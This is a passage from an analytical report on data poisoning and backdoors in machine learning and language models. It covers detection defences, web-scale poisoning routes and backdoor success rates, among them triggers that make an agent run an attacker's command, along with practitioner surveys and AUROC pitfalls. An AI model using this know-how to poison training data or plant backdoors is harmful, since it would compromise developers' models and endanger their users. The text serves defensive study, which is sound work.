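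Outlier filters have even less to measure in text written for language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors designed for text, together with a language model that judged the quality of each example. The data contained 5,040 harmless mathematics exercises and 100 poisoned ones, which were on topic and contained nothing harmful. Most configurations of the detectors caught none of the poisoned exercises. The same researchers had designed the attack, so another team might have got better results from the detectors.

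### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

A filter that measures how much an example harms the model, instead of how unusual it is, could keep examples that are unusual but legitimate. In one such defence, the defender trains one model with a candidate example and another without it, compares their errors on a trusted set, and rejects the example if it makes the model worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed this defence for spam filters in 2008, Paudice and colleagues describe it, and Microsoft's guidance lists a similar test.

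Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 emails and the filter gets 30 of them wrong. An attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary business letters, so that the retrained filter will block good mail. If adding one such message to the training data raises errors to 42, the defender discards it. But a message that changes no decision would pass, even if a hundred like it could together do serious damage. Testing examples in batches catches more of these messages, but rejecting a batch also discards any honest examples in it.

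Paudice and colleagues reported that the method was effective against some attacks, but it requires retraining the model once for every example tested. Later researchers found ways to estimate an example's effect without retraining, so a person can at least review the most influential examples first. When data are scarce and each example has many features, the test can also react to chance patterns in the trusted set and reject legitimate examples.

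A trusted set reveals only harm that affects the kinds of examples it contains. If it has no Finnish messages with spreadsheets, a model can lose all ability to judge such messages without making any more errors on the set. Accuracy tests are even less useful against backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran standard tests on language models with and without a backdoor. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

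### Searching the model's internal representations

A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged may still affect how the model processes the poisoned examples. An attacker might add a yellow sticker to pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limits. A model trained on these pictures learns to answer "speed limit" from either the number on a genuine sign or the sticker on a poisoned one. The defender runs every training picture with that label through the model and records the activations in one of its later layers. If the activations form a large group and a small one, the defender inspects or deletes the pictures in the small group and trains a new model on the rest.

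Another version looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. Suppose honest pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, while the poisoned pictures make up a share ε of the class and lie a distance δ away in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²

With ε = 5% and δ = 4, the variance along this direction is 1.76, so the direction stands out and the defender can delete the pictures that lie furthest along it. With ε = 0.1% and the same δ, the variance is 1.016, and random variation could easily hide the difference from 1.

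Both versions need enough poison to form a group, but not so much that it becomes the majority. They also assume that a separate group is evidence of tampering, but signs photographed at night or signs from a country with a different design might also form one. A defender who deletes small groups automatically will remove these benign anomalies and leave the model worse at recognising them.

An attacker can try to make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the trigger is a common word, usually related in meaning to the attacker's chosen output. The researchers represented clean and poisoned examples with CLIP, an existing model of images and text, and the distances they measured for the two kinds largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them well. This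 is weaker evidence against searching the poisoned model itself, because that model has had to learn the trigger and CLIP has not.

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes data cleaning, training methods that reduce the effect of suspect examples, and checks on the finished model. The American research programme TrojAI set out to test this last kind of detector. Checks on finished models need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data.

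### Altering data collected from the web

In these experiments the researchers placed the poison in the training set themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because the images would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

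An attack can succeed by changing a very small share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of the tests. In another experiment with 1,000 altered images, a safety filter wrongly classed a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

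Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if editors undo the edit an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, but expected account bans and editing limits to prevent an attack of that size. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

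Researchers found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison data. In LAION-400M, some 183 million images had changed within about nine months. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains hosting them, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. In a smaller collection, the one domain that matched the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. A detector that treated every changed image as an attack would have raised a vast number of false alarms.

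Attackers without $60 can post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set. They simulated each step on real crawled pages without posting anything on live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove junk:

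0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were hostile. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with hostile comments, so the filters were selecting for page quality rather than detecting poison. The estimate covers one public set of filters, and it may overstate the attacker's opportunity if websites block automated posting.

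### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more data, and also varied the amount of data for the two smaller sizes. For each combination of model size and data amount, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random points in training. They repeated each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

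The backdoor was deliberately simple and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and considered a rise above 50 noticeable. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

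The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in tests of other backdoors. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, chosen data set), made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

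Hu and colleagues tested that a year later with a more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent run a command the attacker chose. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

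These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for every kind of backdoor. The 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare-string trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with the full amount. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave only 0.8%. A success rate of 1.4% could still be useful to an attacker if many people use the agent, but the low rate suggests that more complicated behaviour needs more poison, at least if it has to survive later training.

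Larger models aren't always easier to poison either. Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for one car brand over another, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data shifted the largest model's preference by 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning, only 2.6 points of that shift remained, while smaller models kept more of the effect. One possible reason these results differ from those for backdoors is that clean fine-tuning affects how a model talks about products in general but never includes a backdoor's trigger. Timing may also matter, since Halder and colleagues found that language models' sensitivity to poison changed during training.

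### Why growing data sets make detection harder

With a fixed number of poisoned documents, each increase in clean data makes the poison a smaller part of any statistic. Suppose, optimistically, that a detector gives honest documents scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 250 poisoned documents score 4 on average. In a set of n documents, the poison raises the overall mean by 4 × 250/n. The mean also varies by chance, by about 1/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

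1,000/√n

If the detector flags every document that scores above 3 and the scores follow normal distributions, it flags about 210 of the poisoned documents. The number of unpoisoned documents it flags grows with the size of the data set.

| Documents in the set | Signal-to-noise ratio | Poisoned documents flagged | Honest documents flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 210 | 13 |
| 1 million | 1 | 210 | 1,350 |
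| 100 million | 0.1 | 210 | 135,000 |

In the smallest set, a routine check of the average score would reveal the attack, and a person could read all the flagged documents in a day or two. In the largest set, the average score does not reveal the attack, and one in 640 flagged documents is poisoned.

However, a developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them. The 135,000 legitimate documents among them make up 0.135% of the data, the same proportion as in the smaller sets, and deleting them doesn't leave a user without an answer, as wrongly blocking a chatbot request does. False alarms therefore matter less here than in most detection problems, unless the deleted documents contain most of the data's information about a rare subject.

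Missed poison is the bigger problem. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for an attack, as in the gibberish experiment, then to stop the attack the filter must catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need to find almost all of the poison. They also found that poison written as ordinary prose was more effective than poison in a conspicuous format. Such documents would not score 4 on most detectors. If they scored like clean documents, the filter would delete 0.135% of them too, which would barely affect the attack.

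### Checking provenance

Provenance checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a document looks like. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single pixel or letter. Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of an image collection publish the hash of every image as they first saw it. A user's download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain after the hashes were recorded from slipping altered images into the user's copy.

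Checking images against their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. One collection listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, because websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, although Carlini and colleagues had found no attack in that collection. A hash reveals any change to a file, but not whether the change is malicious. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep most of the harmless images, but attackers can design images to fool them.

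Six of the collections now publish hashes, and the most widely used download program has an option to check them. Three collections released after the researchers first reported the problem did not include hashes.

A digital signature on the list of hashes lets a user verify that the list comes from the maintainers and that nobody has altered it since they signed it. The signature doesn't help if the content was already poisoned when the maintainers recorded its hashes, or if attackers have taken over the signer's systems. The bad oil data in Marshall's story could have carried a valid signature, since it came from the genuine provider.

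Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back each Wikipedia snapshot and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors would undo 50% of malicious edits during a five-minute delay and 90% during a one-day delay. Taking articles in random order would also make it harder for an attacker to time an edit. Neither measure stops an edit that looks correct to human readers, and both work less well for rarely read articles and for languages with few editors.

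Developers can also limit how much they take from sources that anyone can write to. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recently added text. A developer might cap the number of documents from any one website. With a cap of 50, an attacker who needs 250 documents must control at least five sites, which is a small obstacle. These limits penalise honest sources too. A language with few speakers may have most of its online text on a handful of forums, and a developer who distrusts forums will lose much of it.

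Rollback means restoring a version of the model from before the poison arrived. It requires dated copies of the model and a record of which data went into each. For a spam filter that retrains every night, going back a week may be only a minor setback. For a large language model, removing poison from the original training data may mean retraining from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out. Rollback limits how long the harm lasts, but someone must first discover the poison and work out when it arrived.

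A contributor who is authorized to submit data but intends harm can pass all these checks. Souly and colleagues note that developers often hire outside contractors to write fine-tuning data and that an attacker could be among them, though few researchers have studied how practical this would be. The contractor's files would match their hashes, carry a genuine signature and come from an approved source. Provenance records still make the attack riskier for the contractor, because they identify who submitted the data. If the developer discovers one poisoned example, it can find everything else that person submitted, whereas a content filter that missed the first example would probably miss the others.

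Hu and colleagues recommend treating the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but because nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and a program outside the model can block that command or ask the user to confirm it.

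## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Researchers who test a detector know which inputs are malicious because they made them. People who run deployed systems often know only that something has gone wrong, and have to work out whether anyone intended it.

### Anomaly detection in network defence

Network defenders faced the problem of telling malicious inputs from unusual ones long before Microsoft's engineers wrote about it. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of a break-in, and researchers often used anomaly detectors trained on harmless traffic for this task. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used such detectors to defend real networks, despite all the research.

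Part of their answer was that normal traffic varies a lot. A quarterly backup, a new video service or a badly configured printer can each produce traffic that is new to the network. A detector whose profile is wide enough to include all of this leaves intruders plenty of room to hide, while a narrower profile causes constant alarms. Errors also do more harm than they would in a shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can lead to the loss of a company's customer records. And because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

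Sommer and Paxson also described a gap between "unusual" and "an attack". They made essentially the same point as Microsoft's first claim, but more than eight years earlier and about one kind of system.

Later reports from working systems mostly agree, including the 2017 study that found Microsoft's cloud analysts dissatisfied with anomaly detection. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes network defences in which machine learning is only one component. A separate process without machine learning typically handles traffic that matches the signature of a known attack, and administrators may inspect the remaining alarms before they block a suspicious computer. The administrators judge intent, which the detector can't do. The paper also notes that machine learning tends to perform worse over time as the data changes, often for reasons unrelated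 to an attacker.

These sources don't measure how many organisations run anomaly detectors today, so they can't confirm that detectors are still as rare as in 2010. They do suggest that the useful ones have a limited role, as in Microsoft's pipeline for network records.

### Systems that learned from hostile users

Microsoft had encountered problems with untrusted training data before its engineers made the three claims. In 2016 the company released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the bot trained on its conversations as they took place, users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets.

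The manipulation of Tay was easy to notice because the bot's output was public and recognisably abusive. A spam filter trained on equally bad data would only have misfiled some mail, which is harder to notice. The users' intent is less clear. Kakkad and colleagues describe users who had sent such tweets to the bot, while Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, count the case among real attacks and write that attackers poisoned Tay. An abusive tweet doesn't reveal whether its author wanted to retrain the bot, wanted to see how it would reply, or was abusive to everyone. Many similar messages from people who had agreed on a plan would be better evidence of intent, but the effect on the bot would be the same either way.

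The Tay episode supports the part of Microsoft's second claim about contributors, since people with no special access supplied data that the system learned from. It does not support the idea of a slow, unnoticed rise in trust, because the episode lasted a day and was widely noticed.

Mink and colleagues also mention an attack on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for analysis. Attackers poisoned its malware detection so that it classed harmless files as malware. Marshall and colleagues had described much the same attack as a hypothetical example, with antivirus software as the harmless file. This kind of poisoning is likely to be noticed, because a company whose program is suddenly blocked everywhere will probably complain. But the complaint shows only that the classification is wrong, not that someone attacked the system, since honest contributors can also submit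 wrong labels.

An accident can look much like an attack. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed practitioners, one of whom, at a malware-detection company, reported "something kind of like a poisoning attack". One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker. An attacker could have flooded the model with samples of the same family, and those samples might have looked no different. In this case, a fault in the company's own data pipeline ruled out an attack.

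Another participant described deliberate poisoning by employees of a partner firm who labelled training examples at the company's request. The employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. A deliberately wrong label looks just like a mistake made through tiredness, so the participant's explanation depends on knowing that the labellers feared automation.

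Intent is easier to establish when the attack is a fraud. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who evaded the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. An impersonated customer can say that she wasn't the person in front of the camera, and no analysis of the image could supply that evidence.

### Simple tricks against a phishing detector

Most laboratory attacks on image classifiers use gradients. A model's gradient describes how small changes to the input change its output, so an attacker who can compute it knows which pixels to alter and in which direction. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included engineers from Meta and the security company Norton, asked whether attackers outside the laboratory also use gradients. They found that recorded attacks on working systems were mostly guesswork, either indiscriminate or guided by a rough rule of thumb.

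One of their case studies concerns phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that lists of known phishing sites can't keep up with new ones, so some security companies have begun to use machine learning to check whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand. An attacker can weaken the resemblance without any mathematics, for example by blurring or omitting the logo.

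Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused one company's commercial detector, and published screenshots of 100 pages that they call "evasive". They report no evidence that anyone had used adversarial examples against the detector, since simple tricks had been enough to confuse it.

These data are good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses complicated ones, because the analysts saw only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that attackers can control a network's confidence as well as its answer. A well-made adversarial example might therefore lead the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and that page would never have reached the analysts.

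Apruzzese and colleagues make two further arguments that don't depend on those pages. The first is that an attacker who can't tell success from failure has great difficulty improving an attack step by step, the way the adaptive attackers in the experiments did. They call a machine learning system "invisible" if the people subject to its decisions can't readily observe its operation, and give Facebook's spam defences as an example. Research papers usually assume a single classifier whose decision on a post is immediately visible to the person who wrote it. On an invisible system, the spammer may not learn whether, when or why anything happened. Any response may come late, and other systems may have influenced it.

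The other argument is about money. In a July 2022 Twitter discussion, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, not optimising an adversarial example. Since plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" An attacker who thinks about costs in the same way will use the cheapest attack that works.

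*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this reasoning to network intrusion detection. Real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients, and these systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The measurements they use are also closely linked, so an attacker who changes the number of packets, for instance, would usually change the amount of data too. The paper concludes that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are the most practical attacks, and that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in this field to justify their drawbacks. It also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm it.

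Researchers reasonably reply, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, that a defence that works only because attackers haven't tried very hard, or don't know how it works, may fail once that changes. Attackers can also use expertise in place of computation. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an evasion competition to show how much time and knowledge of the field matter, and another case in which expert knowledge was enough to fool malware detectors designed with attackers in mind.

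Between 2019 and 2021, the four leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 89% of these tested only neural networks and 63% focused on images. Real attacks can be much simpler, such as a spammer rewording a message. But their simplicity does little to ease the concern raised by Microsoft's first claim. If a missing logo can confuse a detector, the detector has trouble with malicious inputs even when attackers don't compute gradients.

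The argument from invisibility also applies less to chatbots, because anyone can send a prompt and read the reply within seconds. This gives an attacker the feedback that Facebook's spammer lacks. The adaptive attacks in the language model experiments are closer to what a real attacker could do than the gradient attacks on image classifiers were.

### Tools and monitoring

Surveys of practitioners can uncover attacks that never became public, and can also show whether anybody was looking for them. In the earliest of these surveys, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They report in one place that 22 of 25 lacked the right tools, and in another that 22 answered no and three answered yes to the question "Do you secure your ML systems today".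 An organisation might lack good tools and still do something to secure its systems, so it is unclear which question the 22 were answering.

Other answers help to explain the number. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that widely used machine learning libraries were already secure because large companies had published them. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with attacks.

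Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most of the research at the time. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay had something to do with this. A financial technology company told them that it feared a similar attack on the system that recommends products to its customers. (Each organisation could pick only one attack, yet the published counts add up to 29, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

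The security staff also had little evidence to examine. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe machine learning environments as "illegible" to analysts, and recommend that developers first carry out the attacks they consider most harmful and check that each one leaves a trace in the logs. Without such a trace, an analyst investigating a suspicious change in a model would have no evidence to start from, however good the published detection methods were.

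Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies don't use the defences researchers have published. The participants had one to 14 years of experience and worked on projects such as sales forecasts, automated transcription and product recommendations for a bank. The interviewers asked about these projects before mentioning security, to see whether anyone would raise it unprompted. None of the 21 reported monitoring their models for attacks, and almost none had tested a model against an attacker, or considered doing so, before releasing it.

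One reason was that employers rarely asked them to learn about attacks, and most of the available material was in research papers. Several believed that machine learning and security were separate fields. Nobody was clearly responsible for defending the model, and the security and machine learning teams rarely spoke to each other. Participants also lacked access to product-ready defences. This last complaint resembles Andrew Marshall's wish for protections that are on by default, and it came more than three years after Microsoft's third claim.

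Mink and colleagues recruited their participants on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. They wanted to discover reasons rather than measure how common each one was, and 21 people are too few to measure that. Even if a random sample of that size included nobody who monitors for attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 13%. A data scientist may also be unaware of monitoring that the security team does, particularly if the two teams don't talk.

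The survey by Kakkad and colleagues is the most recent, but it adds little. Its 12 participants were recruited partly from a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and partly from a university's alumni message board, and they received $5 for a ten-minute questionnaire. Participants with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. The two results for security have p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, where a p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists. With six comparisons, the usual correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither result meets it.

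A larger 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues similarly found that people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them and reported more countermeasures. They were not significantly more likely to have encountered an attack. An organisation's level of concern may therefore depend more on who works there than on whether it has been attacked.

### Attacks that practitioners have seen

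Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with machine learning, in at least 26 countries, whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of an AI-based system or workflow. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen more than four cases. Few of the participants' descriptions of what had happened were clearly about fooling or corrupting a model.

| What the participant described | Number of participants |
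| --- | --- |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not aimed at machine learning, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described evasion or poisoning. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases was a vague remark about systems that had been "retrained to provide false outputs". The other two cases were the sabotage by the labellers and job seekers spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances. Only these two of the 24 descriptions clearly involve both an attack on a model and a person with a motive.

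Six participants in the questionnaire considered evasion relevant but did not regard it as a security matter. One suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting", an ordinary flaw in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that practitioners often don't separate attacks from harmless failures.

Other participants mentioned incidents only when the questionnaire asked about particular kinds of attack. One had watched users post different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results so that others could get past them. This was an adaptive attack, carried out by hand and without any knowledge of the model. Each comment was probably unremarkable on its own, but the series of attempts and the users' messages to one another revealed the attack.

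About 17% of participants thought an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The research company Gartner was much more pessimistic in 2020, when, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, it predicted that 30% of all cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The survey can't test this prediction directly because it counted people rather than attacks. But only five of the 24 participants who had seen an AI system circumvented described an attack on the learning itself, and the share among all cyberattacks was presumably much lower.

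Participants who dismissed poisoning as irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Some added that a person checked the data. These reasons are sensible, but the labellers who sabotaged their work did have access, and checking the data helps only if the checker can recognise a poisoned example.

The sample has weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues recruited mainly by sending direct messages to people they knew and to members of online communities, and did not pay participants. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or did not find it relevant to their field, which would tend to raise the share of victims among those who stayed. Another declined over confidentiality, which would tend to lower it. About a quarter of participants were academics with no industry experience,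 so the survey may understate how often companies encounter attacks. The 3.6% figure represents only five people, and in a random sample of this size it would be compatible with a true share between about 1% and 8%.

The questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than any of the real attacks. This gives some confidence in their answers, since they were evidently not agreeing with everything they were shown.

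### How much access outsiders have

A low number of reported attacks could mean that attackers have little opportunity. To examine this, Grosse and many of the same colleagues surveyed a larger group of 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer et al., 2023). They asked who could reach each part of a system and compared the answers with what research papers assume.

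About a third of the participants (32.8%) let outsiders only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1% let outsiders both query the model and read its parameters, which is the usual setting for a gradient attack. This supports what Apruzzese and colleagues say about the obstacles attackers face, at least for evasion. However, about 16% of the participants did not limit the number of queries, so an attacker could have kept trying.

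Poisoning papers also tended to make generous assumptions about the attacker's access to training data. Of 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. Most participants (71.6%) said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that anyone could. But a company can restrict access to its final training set and still have collected the data from the public web. About 30% of all participants used no data from public sources, and about 20% took less than a tenth of their data from them. Shares in the middle range that the papers studied were the least common.

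A company that takes only 2% of its data from the web may still be at risk of poisoning, at least if it trains large language models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in such models, whatever share of the training data they made up. Most of the participants' models were probably quite different. More than half used inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers, closer in size to a spreadsheet row or a small picture than to a long document, and nobody has shown that the same result holds for them.

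Restrictions on a company's own data don't prevent attacks through models that someone else trained. Almost half the participants (48.1%) adapted such a model to their own purposes. They therefore depend on data they have never seen and, if the supplier is dishonest, are in much the same position as the bank in the proof about undetectable backdoors.

Of the survey's participants, 35.8% needed answers in real time, and only 11% said that speed didn't matter at all. Many of these systems therefore don't have time for the kind of careful second check, by a person or a larger model, that works well for security logs.

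Security seems to have had little influence on these arrangements. Participants who knew more about security, or about attacks on machine learning in particular, did not give outsiders significantly less access. Those who knew more about AI in general took somewhat less of their data from public sources, but the relationship was weak. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. They also warn that the answers cover only the routes that practitioners know about, so attackers may have more opportunities than the answers show. Most participants worked in Europe or North America, and 70 of the 271 left part of the questionnaire blank.

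### Attacks that nobody notices

Restricted access can explain some of the shortage of reported attacks. Poor detection could explain some of it too, and Mink and colleagues warn that published cases may understate the true number for this reason. Roughly,

share reporting an attack = share attacked × chance of noticing it × chance of reporting it

In the 2022 survey, 3.6% of participants reported an attack. Assuming they report every attack they notice, the share who had met an attack would be about 4% if they notice nine in ten, and 18% if they notice one in five. Some of the reported attacks may have been accidents, which would inflate these estimates. Without the two vehicle cases, the reported share falls to 2.2%.

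In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack on their system. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Numbers picked at random from that scale would have about the same average and quartiles. Grosse and colleagues discarded the question because the answers contained too little information to analyse.

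## Common tests and measures for detectors

Published results for detectors are hard to compare because each laboratory chooses its own attacks, harmless data and scoring method. This makes it harder for a company that can't tell how many attacks it misses to choose a detector based on those results.

### What two laboratories must agree on

When two laboratories each report that their detector catches 90% of attacks, a reader cannot compare the figures without knowing what the attackers knew, what they could change and how many attempts they had. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, so the laboratories also have to agree on whether the attack adapts to the detector.

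The harmless data matters just as much. The detector in the earlier example flagged half of the benign anomalies and one in a thousand ordinary inputs. Its false positive rate is 0.1% if the harmless test data contains only ordinary inputs, 0.6% if 1% of that data is anomalies, and 25% if half is. All three figures are correct, but readers need to know what the harmless data contained to use them.

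Finally, the laboratories must compare detection rates at the same false positive rate, because a stricter threshold lowers both.

### AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting a single measure that covers all of them. As the threshold moves from strict to loose, the detection rate and the false positive rate both rise from 0 to 100%. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is called AUROC or ROC-AUC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

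Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless input but can't distinguish the other 10% from harmless inputs at all. Its AUROC is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Detector B scores every attack above 90% of the harmless inputs but can't distinguish attacks from the remaining 10%. A randomly chosen attack therefore scores higher than 90% of harmless inputs every time and higher than the rest half the time, which again gives 0.95.

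| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| Detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Detection rate at a false positive rate of 10% | 91% | 100% |
| False positive rate when 95% of attacks are caught | 50% | 9.5% |

Detector B behaves like a good anomaly detector at a service where a tenth of harmless inputs are anomalies. It reliably flags unusual inputs but doesn't separate attacks from harmless anomalies. With 100 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, detector A would catch 90 of the attacks and detector B would catch one. But a company with a cheap and accurate second check might prefer B, since it could send a tenth of its traffic to that check and miss no attacks.

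Measuring detection at a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of harmless data. At that rate, a test with 1,000 harmless inputs would produce one false alarm on average, and a test with 10,000 would produce about ten, give or take three. AUROC needs far fewer inputs, which may be one reason for its popularity.

### NIST on the state of evaluation

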